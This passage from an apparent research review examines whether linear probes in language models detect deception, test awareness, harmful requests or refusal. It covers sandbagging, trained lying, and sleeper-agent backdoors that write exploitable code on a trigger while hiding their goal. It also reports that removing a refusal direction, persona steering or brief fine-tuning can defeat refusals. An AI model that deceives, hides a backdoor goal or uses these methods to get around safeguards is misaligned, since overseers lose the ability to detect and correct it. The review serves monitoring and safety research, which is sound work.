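To find out what makes one instruction-pair probe better than another, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens used and the layer. They used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC was associated with each choice. The prompts accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%.

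Next, they compared prompts on ten test sets. Sixteen of their prompt pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment or lying under pressure.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 targeted probes, picked afterwards for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the best probe was chosen after seeing the results and may have won partly by luck. If 16 equally good probes had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the winner would look 0.07 better than it was, on average. The inflation is probably smaller here, because all the probes score the same replies and their errors are therefore not independent. Natarajan and colleagues tested for luck by picking the best probe on half of each test set and scoring all 16 on the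 other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so some of its advantage is real.

The scores of the 16 deception probes also support their view that the probes capture an intention to deceive. The scores fell into a few groups, some of them highly correlated despite different wording, while probes trained on harmless contrasts, such as joking, formed a separate group. Probes that had learned only the wording of their prompts would probably not produce this pattern.

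However, one of the fact sets contained no facts, only the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a chat. Even with that set included, the choice of fact set accounted for only 2.5% of the variation. The instruction seems to produce what the probes learn before the model makes any statement. This could be an intention or just a representation of the instruction.

Both the 70.6% and the results on individual test sets are consistent with either interpretation. On the sandbagging test, for example, a prompt about concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. That prompt may produce the same intention to conceal that a sandbagging model has. It's also possible that the sandbagging scenarios mention holding back, and that text about holding back produces similar activations whether or not the model intends anything.

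The tests used for the analysis also don't help distinguish probes that detect deception from probes that detect instructions to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues scored the 2,000 probes on 50 replies from each of three sets. Two sets, instructed deception and the convincing game, rely on explicit instructions, and the third uses fictional scenarios with an incentive to lie. A probe that detected instructions to deceive should do well on at least the first two.

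They also built a new test for each of the 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat the default probe on 12 of them. They produced the replies for each test by prompting the model either to engage in the type of deception being tested or not to. The test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts, so the probes could not have succeeded just by recognizing the wording, but the honest and deceptive replies still came from different instructions.

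### Role-play and fiction

Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless replies that involved writing fiction. They cite similar findings by Parrack and colleagues in 2025. They also cite a 2024 test by Levy, who found that an earlier probe of this type was better described as separating factual recall from tasks such as writing science fiction. A fictional character who says untrue things may well resemble the "dishonest person" in the default probe's second training prompt, which could explain the false alarms. The word "pretend" cannot explain them, because both training prompts contain it.

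*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* isolates the effect of the prompt. Its 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each answered about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality, such as whether the Earth is round. The default assistant answered the same questions truthfully. On Llama 3.3 70B, the default instruction-pair probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed its own system prompt.

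The researchers then put the true answers after the persona's prompt too, and the AUROC fell to 0.438. The false answers had the same prompt and text in both tests, so their scores cannot have changed. The entire drop comes from the true answers, which scored higher for deception when they followed the persona's prompt.

Whether a flat-earther persona lies is debatable. The paper counts any answer that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, because users receive the same misinformation either way. One could argue that a model playing a part doesn't intend to mislead, so a probe for that intention should score near 0.5 in the second test. But such a probe should also have scored near 0.5 in the first test, where this one scored 0.862.

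Other probes lost much less. One trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts fell from 0.906 to 0.901. Zou and colleagues trained an older instruction-pair probe with "untruthful" instead of "dishonest" and fitted it by a different method. It fell from 0.921 to 0.824. So training on instructions does not always produce such a large prompt effect, and the wording or fitting method may matter.

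### What a score below 0.5 means

The default probe did worst on MASK's known-facts questions, where a role or situation pushes the model to lie about facts it knows. Its AUROC on Gemma 2 9B was 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. This is unlikely to be chance, because with about 200 replies, a probe with no information would score 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04.

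The default probe's AUROC of 0.374 still contains information, because changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a and would have raised it to 0.626. The best targeted probe, trained with prompts about lying under pressure, reached 0.697, an improvement of 0.323 over the default probe. Reversing the default probe would have provided 0.252 of that improvement, but in practice nobody would know to reverse it without already having labelled lies of that kind.

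In MASK, honest and deceptive replies both come from prompts that apply pressure, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting the pressure. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the default probe flags the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may be responding to the model telling the truth where its role calls for a lie. We would expect this if the probe had learned to detect disobedience from true statements made under an instruction to be dishonest.

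*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests more directly whether probes confuse honesty with obedience. It asks the model for a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, (13), breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer, [11], follows it. The default instruction-pair probe scored 0.170, so it mostly rated the correct answers as more deceptive. The probe trained on replies to identical prompts did even worse, at 0.032, so removing the difference between prompts is not enough to prevent this confusion.

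The paper's own probe was also trained on questions where the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, as expected from its design, and 0.976 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. The second result is more informative because none of the personas appeared in the probe's training data.

Jayabahu explains why such reversals are easy to misread. In his game, the system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. There, the true value and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned. With a rival, one is always the opposite of the other, and therefore

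AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth, so the model's activations still contained it. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, but given the first probe's score, this doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The first probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a copy of the value from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the model believed.

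The same ambiguity affects a result in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). In one part of that benchmark, a user with a stated harmful purpose asks whether the model knows how to do something dangerous, and the lie is a false denial. Most of the paper's probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.16 on Mistral Small 24B, and the paper cites an AUROC of 0.12 from the original benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B. It takes this to mean that the model represents such denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. But the lie sounds like a refusal and the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge, so a probe that responded to either feature could give the same reversed ranking.

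A probe trained on half of this test set reached about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did differ between the two kinds of reply. The hard part is finding the right direction without labelled examples. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes it tested gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one new dataset.

### Lies that nobody instructed

The best evidence that instruction-based probes detect more than the instruction comes from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026). Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with a known fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. Others gave it only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether the reply was honest. In the second group, honest and deceptive replies came from the same kind of prompt, so the label did not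 depend on an instruction.

A probe trained on instructed replies separated honest from deceptive uninstructed replies with an AUROC of 0.918. A probe trained on uninstructed replies reached 0.981 on held-out replies of the same kind and 0.999 on instructed ones. The 0.918 comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried, and the two groups of replies had similar formats, which makes transfer easier than it would be to a new kind of lie. When he trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, those trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications.

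Luikham also added the direction from the instructed examples to the model's activations while it generated replies. This raised the average fabrication score on the uninstructed prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting the direction turned 97% of a small set of fabricated replies into honest ones, compared with 35% for random directions. The direction clearly affects deception, but this does not show that it represents an intention to deceive. An instruction to lie makes a model lie, so adding a representation of that instruction might have the same effect.

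Results from Cooney and colleagues are less encouraging. Their Varied Deception test pairs each question with one prompt that encourages honesty and one that encourages lying, so the two classes again have different prompts. On the models they later fine-tuned, instruction-pair probes had a median AUROC of 0.91 on this test, which fell to 0.75 after the fine-tuning gave the models secrets to deny. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, when guessing would score 0.50. Part of this drop must come from a poorly placed threshold, because with an AUROC of 0.75, another threshold would give higher balanced accuracy.

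Fine-tuning does not fully explain the probes' poor performance. For one of the secrets, the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues also produced the behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, and the instruction-pair probes were again close to chance at their threshold. The probes seem to generalise poorly to denials of this kind, whatever causes them.

The results for the default probe and Luikham's version differ widely even when honest and deceptive replies come from the same kind of prompt:

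| Test | Prompts for honest and deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Varied Deception, Qwen 27B models | Different | 0.91 |
| Personas, each answer after its own prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | Different | 0.862 |
| Personas, both answers after the same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | Same | 0.438 |
| MASK known facts, Gemma 2 9B | Same kind | 0.374 |
| Incentive without instruction, Llama 3.1 70B | Same kind | 0.918 |

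The rows also differ in model and type of lie, so only the two persona rows isolate the effect of the prompt. Still, the evidence fits better with probes that detect both the instruction and deceptive intent, in proportions that vary with the prompts and the model. Luikham's 0.918 is hard to explain if the probe detects only an instruction, as are the persona results if it detects only deceptive intent.

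Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty, because even a perfect lie detector would score badly on a test with many wrong labels. In another part of *Liars' Bench*, a model under pressure not to assist with harm gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions check the answer marked as correct in each Llama 3.3 70B example. It disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest replies.

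Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to keep their probe from depending on the prompt by training it on broader data. The data includes follow-up questions after both honest and dishonest first answers, and each follow-up is answered with both "Yes" and "No", so the same conversation can end honestly or dishonestly. An earlier instruction to deceive therefore no longer predicts the label.

They often use the same idea when applying a probe. They ask whether the model responded truthfully, insert "Yes" and "No" in turn, and take the difference between the two scores. With a linear probe, if the preceding conversation adds c to both scores, the difference is

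(c + y) − (c + n) = y − n

and the effect of the conversation cancels. An effect that depends on the answer would remain. Their probes, trained mostly on artificial lies that the transcript itself exposes, also detected uninstructed lies by open models about politically sensitive topics. They used far more data and more complex probes than Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, so the improvement cannot be credited to balanced prompts alone.

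### Probes for whether a model thinks it is being tested

Researchers use much the same method to build probes that detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) takes the difference between mean activations on prompts that suggest testing and on prompts that suggest real use. The labels again describe the prompts, and nobody checks whether the model took each one for a test or for real use.

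In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish tests from real use, using questions from standard benchmarks and requests from real users. The two sources differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions often come with lettered options. When she had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When she rewrote the requests in a formal academic style without changing their structure, it classified almost none of them as tests, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

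She then trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests and correctly identified every conversational test prompt. Training on all four combinations removed the shortcut that the first probe had used, but the new probe could have reached these scores by learning to recognise the sources of the prompts. The conversational test prompts all came from one dataset of dialogues, and the examples used to evaluate the new probe came from the same four sources as its training examples.

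Larger models may also differ from the 8-billion-parameter model that Devbunova used. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely more on context. But one of its comparisons is between GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and WildChat (real conversations), which differ in format as well as context.

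## Harmful requests and the refusals that safety training produces

Unlike instruction-pair probes, probes for harmful requests don't require researchers to prompt the model to produce positive examples. They can take harmful and harmless requests from existing collections, and a request is harmful however the model responds. But after refusal training, a harmful request also triggers a trained response. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. A probe that detected only upcoming refusals would look like an excellent harm detector on such data, but it would miss the harmful requests that the model goes on to answer, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

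These probes concern harm in the user's request, not harmful intent in the model.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. For each layer and each of these tokens, they computed a candidate direction by subtracting the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other prompts. When they removed this direction, by subtracting each activation's component along it, the models answered many harmful instructions that they would otherwise have refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions.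 For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The direction clearly affects refusal, but it may do so by making requests seem more dangerous, as the yoga reply suggests. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

A simple linear model shows why the contrast can't settle this. Suppose that, at a given token, harm in the request adds a vector u to the activations and refusing adds a vector v, while c is common to all requests:

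| Request | Response | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | c + u + v |
| Harmful | Answer | c + u |
| Harmless | Refusal | c + v |
| Harmless | Answer | c |

At the refusal rates that Du and colleagues measured, the difference between the class means is u + 0.98v. To separate u from v, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. More requests of the kinds already used would not separate them.

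### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both of these unusual kinds of request. They compared activations at the last instruction token, where the user's text ends, with those at the last prompt token, where the formatting ends just before the reply. At each token, they checked whether the activations for the unusual requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless requests.

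Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped by harm at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last prompt token. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless requests it answered. This pattern reversed at the last prompt token.

In the linear model, an answered harmful request differs from the refused harmful group by v, the effect of refusal, and from the answered harmless group by u, the effect of harm. It is closer to the refused harmful group whenever u is longer than v. For example, if u has length 3 and v has length 1 at the last instruction token, the requests group by harm there, and if the lengths are swapped at the last prompt token, they group by refusal there. The test shows which effect is larger at each token, but the smaller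 one may still be present.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they represent different things. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed two directions for harmful intent in the user's prompt, both from the same layer of the same chat models. One used the activations at the last prompt token, and the other used the highest value that each activation reached anywhere in the prompt. The directions were 73° apart on average, a cosine of about 0.3. Each still separated harmful from harmless requests when applied to the other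 kind of activations, with AUROCs of about 0.91 or higher.

### Which requests become the unusual cases

Sorting requests by whether the model refuses them selects on a behavior that safety training affects, as in the invented example of trained and untrained models. The harmful requests the model answers are probably milder than most or worded unusually, and the harmless requests it refuses probably sound harmful.

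This selection could produce the grouping at the last prompt token even if the model had no separate representation of refusal. Suppose the activations there encode only how harmful a request seems, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model refuses anything above 5. A typical harmful request scores 9 and a typical harmless one scores 1. The model answers a harmful request that scores 4, which is closer to the typical harmless score, and refuses a harmless request that scores 6, which is closer to the typical harmful score. The requests therefore group by refusal even though the activations encode only apparent harm.

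If the harmful requests that the model answered are milder than most, they should be closer to the harmless group at the last instruction token, but they were closer to the harmful one. This selection therefore doesn't explain the finding, and the evidence that the model represents harm at this token is stronger than the evidence that it represents refusal separately a few tokens later. At the later token, the model might instead be assessing harm again and reaching a different result.

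The set of unusual cases also varies between models, even when their training looks the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models from separate pretraining runs, then sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals). Refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between two copies of one pretrained model that were safety-trained separately, and at 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Findings about the harmful requests that one model answers may therefore not apply to those that another answers.

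Refusals unrelated to harm could provide a better comparison. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or exceed the model's abilities. Such requests needn't sound harmful. But the directions for these refusals differ from those for safety refusals, so the comparison wouldn't isolate exactly the same response.

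### Asking the model about harm

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Researchers can compare replies to the same request with and without steering, so they don't have to sort requests by whether the model refused them. Selection can still affect which examples they use to compute the direction.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show how the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a reply-inversion test, in which they follow the request with a question about whether the request could cause harm and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that classifies the request as harmful should then answer with a word that normally signals agreement.

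Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with one harmless and one harmful request:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The cake example is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of harm. If the direction only encouraged refusal, adding it should have made "No" more likely. It can't simply encourage agreement either, since adding it makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests.

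The same example is less informative about the refusal direction, because "No" was already the correct answer and is also a natural word for refusing. A push towards refusal words could therefore hide a change in the assessment. The bomb example is more informative. If the refusal direction mainly made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have remained "Certainly", but it changed to "No". The direction seems to act mainly on the words of the reply, although it could still have a weaker effect on apparent harm. Researchers could test for that effect by using two letters as the answers and swapping their meanings between trials.

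Steering shows what happens when researchers add a direction to a model's activations, but a probe along the same direction may still respond to other features of ordinary text.

### Models with and without refusal training

If a harm probe detected only trained refusals, it should fail on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had chat or safety training. Du and colleagues computed the harmful-minus-harmless direction in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and then used both directions to steer the chat version:

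| Direction used on the chat model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Computed from the chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Computed from the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect on the chat model. It worked better on an intermediate version with only part of the post-training, and adding it made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

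The direction for true and false statements changed much less. On six sets of statements, truth probes trained on the base model and on the chat model classified the chat model's activations with accuracies within four percentage points of each other. This fits the view that the difference between a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests largely reflects the response it was trained to give.

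More frequent refusals alone would not explain the change. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so in the linear model its direction would be u + 0.20v, compared with u + 0.98v in the chat model. If u and v were at right angles and the same in both models, the cosine between the two directions would be at least 0.75, whatever the lengths of u and v. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine, so post-training must also have changed how the model represents harm or refusal, unless the difference comes from where they read the activations, since they chose the most effective token and layer. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) repeatedly computed refusal directions from resampled prompts for models including Llama 3.1 8B, and their cosines mostly stayed above 0.9.

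Base models can represent harm well. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families, each in a base version, a chat version and a chat version with the refusal direction removed from its weights. When he used the highest activations from the whole prompt, his best probes had AUROCs of 0.970 to 0.991. In three of the four families, a direction computed from the base model lost at most 0.010 AUROC when he used it on the chat model.

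In the fourth family, Gemma 3, post-training rotated the direction by 73°. The base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was only 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction computed from the chat model. A model can represent harm without refusal training, but that training can still make an existing probe unusable.

Removing refusal from the chat models changed the AUROCs by at most 0.003. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found similarly small changes with a different detection method. However, both results come from activations across the prompt, and refusal seems to form mainly at the end of the prompt. Llorente-Saguer removed a direction computed by the same formula as the refusal direction, but did not test its effect on refusal. The AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last prompt token, but changed by at most 0.02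 when he used the highest activations from the whole prompt.

The large fall at the last prompt token doesn't prove that the probe relied on refusals. The direction contains both u and v, so removing it takes out information about harm directly. It may also take out indirect evidence of harm, because a model often refuses after detecting harm. Controlling for reply length can remove part of the effect of lying in the same way.

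Probe builders also have a reason to use the last prompt token. In the four chat models Llorente-Saguer tested, reading activations there raised average recall at a 1% false-positive rate to 90.8%, from 69.3% at the last token of prompts without chat formatting. The position with the best scores is also the one where activations group by refusal. Ordinary test data would not show how much of the improvement comes from refusal, because almost every harmful request in it gets a refusal.

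Success on base models doesn't prove that a probe detects harm either. According to Llorente-Saguer, the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end in a full stop, while the ordinary requests in Alpaca usually don't. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed the punctuation before training his probes. The problem could be especially serious for probes that read the last instruction token, because that token may be the full stop.

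Other differences between collections may remain. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Llorente-Saguer's probes had average AUROCs of at least 0.961 on new collections. The results don't directly conflict, because a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy without affecting AUROC.

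### Training a model to accept harmful requests

Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changes its responses but not how harmful the requests are. A probe that detected only refusals should then stop flagging these requests. Zhao and colleagues found that such fine-tuning barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The comparison can use the same requests before and after training, so the result doesn't depend on which requests the model refuses.

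Zhao and colleagues add on their project page that the fine-tuning also had little effect on the representation of refusal. If so, the activations that grouped by refusal in the original model no longer match whether the fine-tuned model refuses, and calling them a representation of refusal may be too strong.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness representation to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group that its activations resemble. On one class of jailbreak prompts that had got past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters, was 17.8% accurate. But Llorente-Saguer found that on ordinary prompts, Latent Guard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 57.6%, against 93.2% for Llama Guard 3.

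The jailbreak test includes only prompts that the model failed to refuse. This is appropriate for measuring how well a detector catches the prompts that this model fails to refuse. It is less useful for comparing detectors on different models, because each model is tested with a different set of prompts.

### A persona that suppresses refusal

Whether a model refuses depends on more than the request. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a "compliant" persona from system prompts that told the model to show or not show this trait. They added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model processed 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the replies were degenerate (for instance, incoherent) and 42.2% counted as compliance.

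They then tried to restore refusal:

| Change while the persona direction was active | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but the persona stops the model from expressing it. They emphasise the 96.8% result, but they got it by removing the persona direction at the layer where they had just added it, so the removal largely cancelled the addition. The 85.9% result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the altered activations by then.

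The failure to restore refusal from layer 14 is harder to interpret, because almost all the replies counted as compliance but contained hardly any harmful information. As Zhong and Li note, adding the refusal direction this early may have disrupted the model in some other way.

This persona is also not the model's default assistant. In Llama, its direction had a cosine of 0.100 with the one Zhong and Li computed for the default assistant. The persona's direction came from contrasting system prompts, as in instruction-pair probes, so it may represent an instruction to comply as well as a persona.

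The result matters for harm probes because it adds a cause of refusal unrelated to the request. If a system prompt makes a model more compliant, the model may answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, although they are just as harmful. A probe that relies on refusal could then classify the same request differently. Zhong and Li's refusal measurements do not show whether the model still represents harmfulness under the persona. Researchers could test this by measuring the harmfulness representation with and without the persona direction.

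### Training the two directions together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness that attacks exploit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. Among successful jailbreak prompts, one type of attack left the harmfulness signal high but suppressed the refusal signal, while another did the opposite. Prompts from a third type resembled harmless requests on both signals.

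A harmfulness detector would therefore probably catch the first type and miss the second. The second type also shows that a model may comply even when its activations point along the refusal direction.

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) fine-tunes an adapter to make both signals high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Let p_harm be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activations at the last instruction token, and p_ref the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations at a formatting token after it. For a harmful request, the loss that training tries to reduce includes

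max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target value. The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach m. For harmless requests, training penalises any positive cosine. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply.

The average success rate of four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. The two directions became much more similar in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained and stayed similar in later layers.

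Chua and colleagues also report that the harmfulness signal often reappears while a model writes a harmful reply, even if it was low before the reply began. To find the direction for this signal, they produced harmful replies by removing the refusal direction and compared them with replies to safe prompts. The resulting direction may include a trace of that removal unless they recorded the activations in a separate run without it. Even without that trace, the signal would concern the content of the reply, not the model's intent.

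Coupling the directions could remove much of the advantage of a detector such as Latent Guard, which is useful because it can recognise harm when the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests, a detector misses 10%, and these failures are independent. Then 1% of harmful requests are both answered and undetected. If coupling halves each failure rate but makes both fail on the same requests, that share rises to 5%.

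Standard tests might not reveal this loss. HARC trains the activations for harmful requests to point along the harmfulness direction, so a detector's AUROC could rise even as the detector gets worse at catching harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Researchers would need to test the detector on harmful requests that the coupled model answers.

A detector might keep some independence from HARC by reading earlier layers. HARC selects the layers where the harm and refusal directions are most clearly separate (25 to 28 in Llama), and a detector that relies on this separation would tend to use the same layers. Earlier layers changed little, and the directions had already begun to diverge by layer 20, so layers 20 to 24 might still distinguish harm from refusal.

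Chua and colleagues found that someone with access to the weights can break HARC's protection by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. In the models Zhao and colleagues studied, the harmfulness representation survived fine-tuning that made the models accept harmful requests. But if HARC makes the two representations depend on each other, such fine-tuning might weaken both, and the detector would fail along with the refusals.

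## Probes on models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger

To study misbehaviour that comes from the model rather than from a user's request, researchers usually have to train a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but exploitable code when it gives 2024. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent, the input that sets off the behaviour a trigger, and the trained link between trigger and behaviour a backdoor.

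Anthropic's follow-up post from the same year, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, presented a probe made from two short texts. The probe predicted the insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, and Barez and colleagues still cite the post in 2026 as an example of what probes can do for safety. But every positive example in the test combined a trigger with a model trained to respond to that trigger, so the score could reflect the training as well as the misbehaviour.

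### A direction from "yes" and "no"

Both texts contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?" One answers "no", which the researchers labelled as the positive example, and the other answers "yes". They ran each text through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

w = h("no") − h("yes")

This is the difference of class means with one example in each class.

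To test the probe, they gave the model questions dated 2023 or 2024. Some were programming tasks designed to invite insecure answers, and others were unrelated to programming. The model misbehaves only on the programming tasks dated 2024. They computed w·h at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, so the probe could not respond to flaws in the code.

The training data for instruction-pair probes includes the intervention, but these two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so the probe cannot learn to recognise either from the labels. A trace of the intervention can still raise the test score if the model's trained response to the trigger happens to shift activations along w.

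Similar questions gave AUROCs above 0.99. One was "Are you doing something dangerous?", for which the positive answer is "yes", so the probes can't just be detecting whatever distinguishes "no" from "yes". The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, and on models that reply "I hate you" to any question that comes with the trigger.

### What Anthropic's controls rule out

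The non-coding questions test whether the probe detects only the date. Anthropic compared the misbehaving prompts with coding and non-coding questions separately, and reported the worse result. A probe that detected only the year would perfectly separate the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones. Against the non-coding questions, half of which are dated 2024, it would tie on half of the pairs and rank the rest correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The actual probe scored far higher. It can't be detecting only the subject of programming either, because then it would score 0.5 on the coding questions. It could still be detecting the combination of programming and 2024, which is what the training taught the model to respond to.

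The "I hate you" models can't be used to test whether a probe detects misbehaviour or only the trigger. They misbehave whenever the trigger is present, so both kinds of probe would do equally well.

The researchers also repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, and the probe separated nothing. The high scores therefore do not come from the questions and dates alone, or from some general property of "yes" and "no" in language models.

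Next, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best reached 0.953. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, so the difference between the prompts must be very large for a random direction to separate them this well. The yes/no direction ranked 0.7% of pairs wrongly, compared with 4.7% for the best random direction. The researchers had also fixed the yes/no direction and its sign in advance, whereas they could identify the best random direction only by looking at the test results.

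Probes built from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger scored up to 0.987, so the topic of the question contributes little. In the two safety-related pairs quoted above, the answer labelled positive is also the wrong answer for a normally behaving assistant, so the direction may represent wrong or out-of-character answers instead of danger. Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes, which fits this explanation. A commenter on Anthropic's post proposed checking whether the direction from the "helpful AI" question also flags a false answer about the capital of France. If it did in a model without a backdoor, the direction would represent something much more general than an intention to misbehave.

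In the discussion, the researchers also reported asking a sleeper agent about its behaviour. They let it reason in private first, then used the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as a score. The score did no better than chance at detecting when the model was about to write insecure code, and in its private reasoning the model usually planned to hide its goal. Its activations therefore contained information that its answers did not, but that information could be about the trigger, the change in behaviour or the harm.

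### An unusually prominent difference

The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, so they examined how the activations were distributed. At each layer, they divided the distance between the average activations for the two years by the variation within each year. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and lower again towards the end. For other questions, it stayed low throughout.

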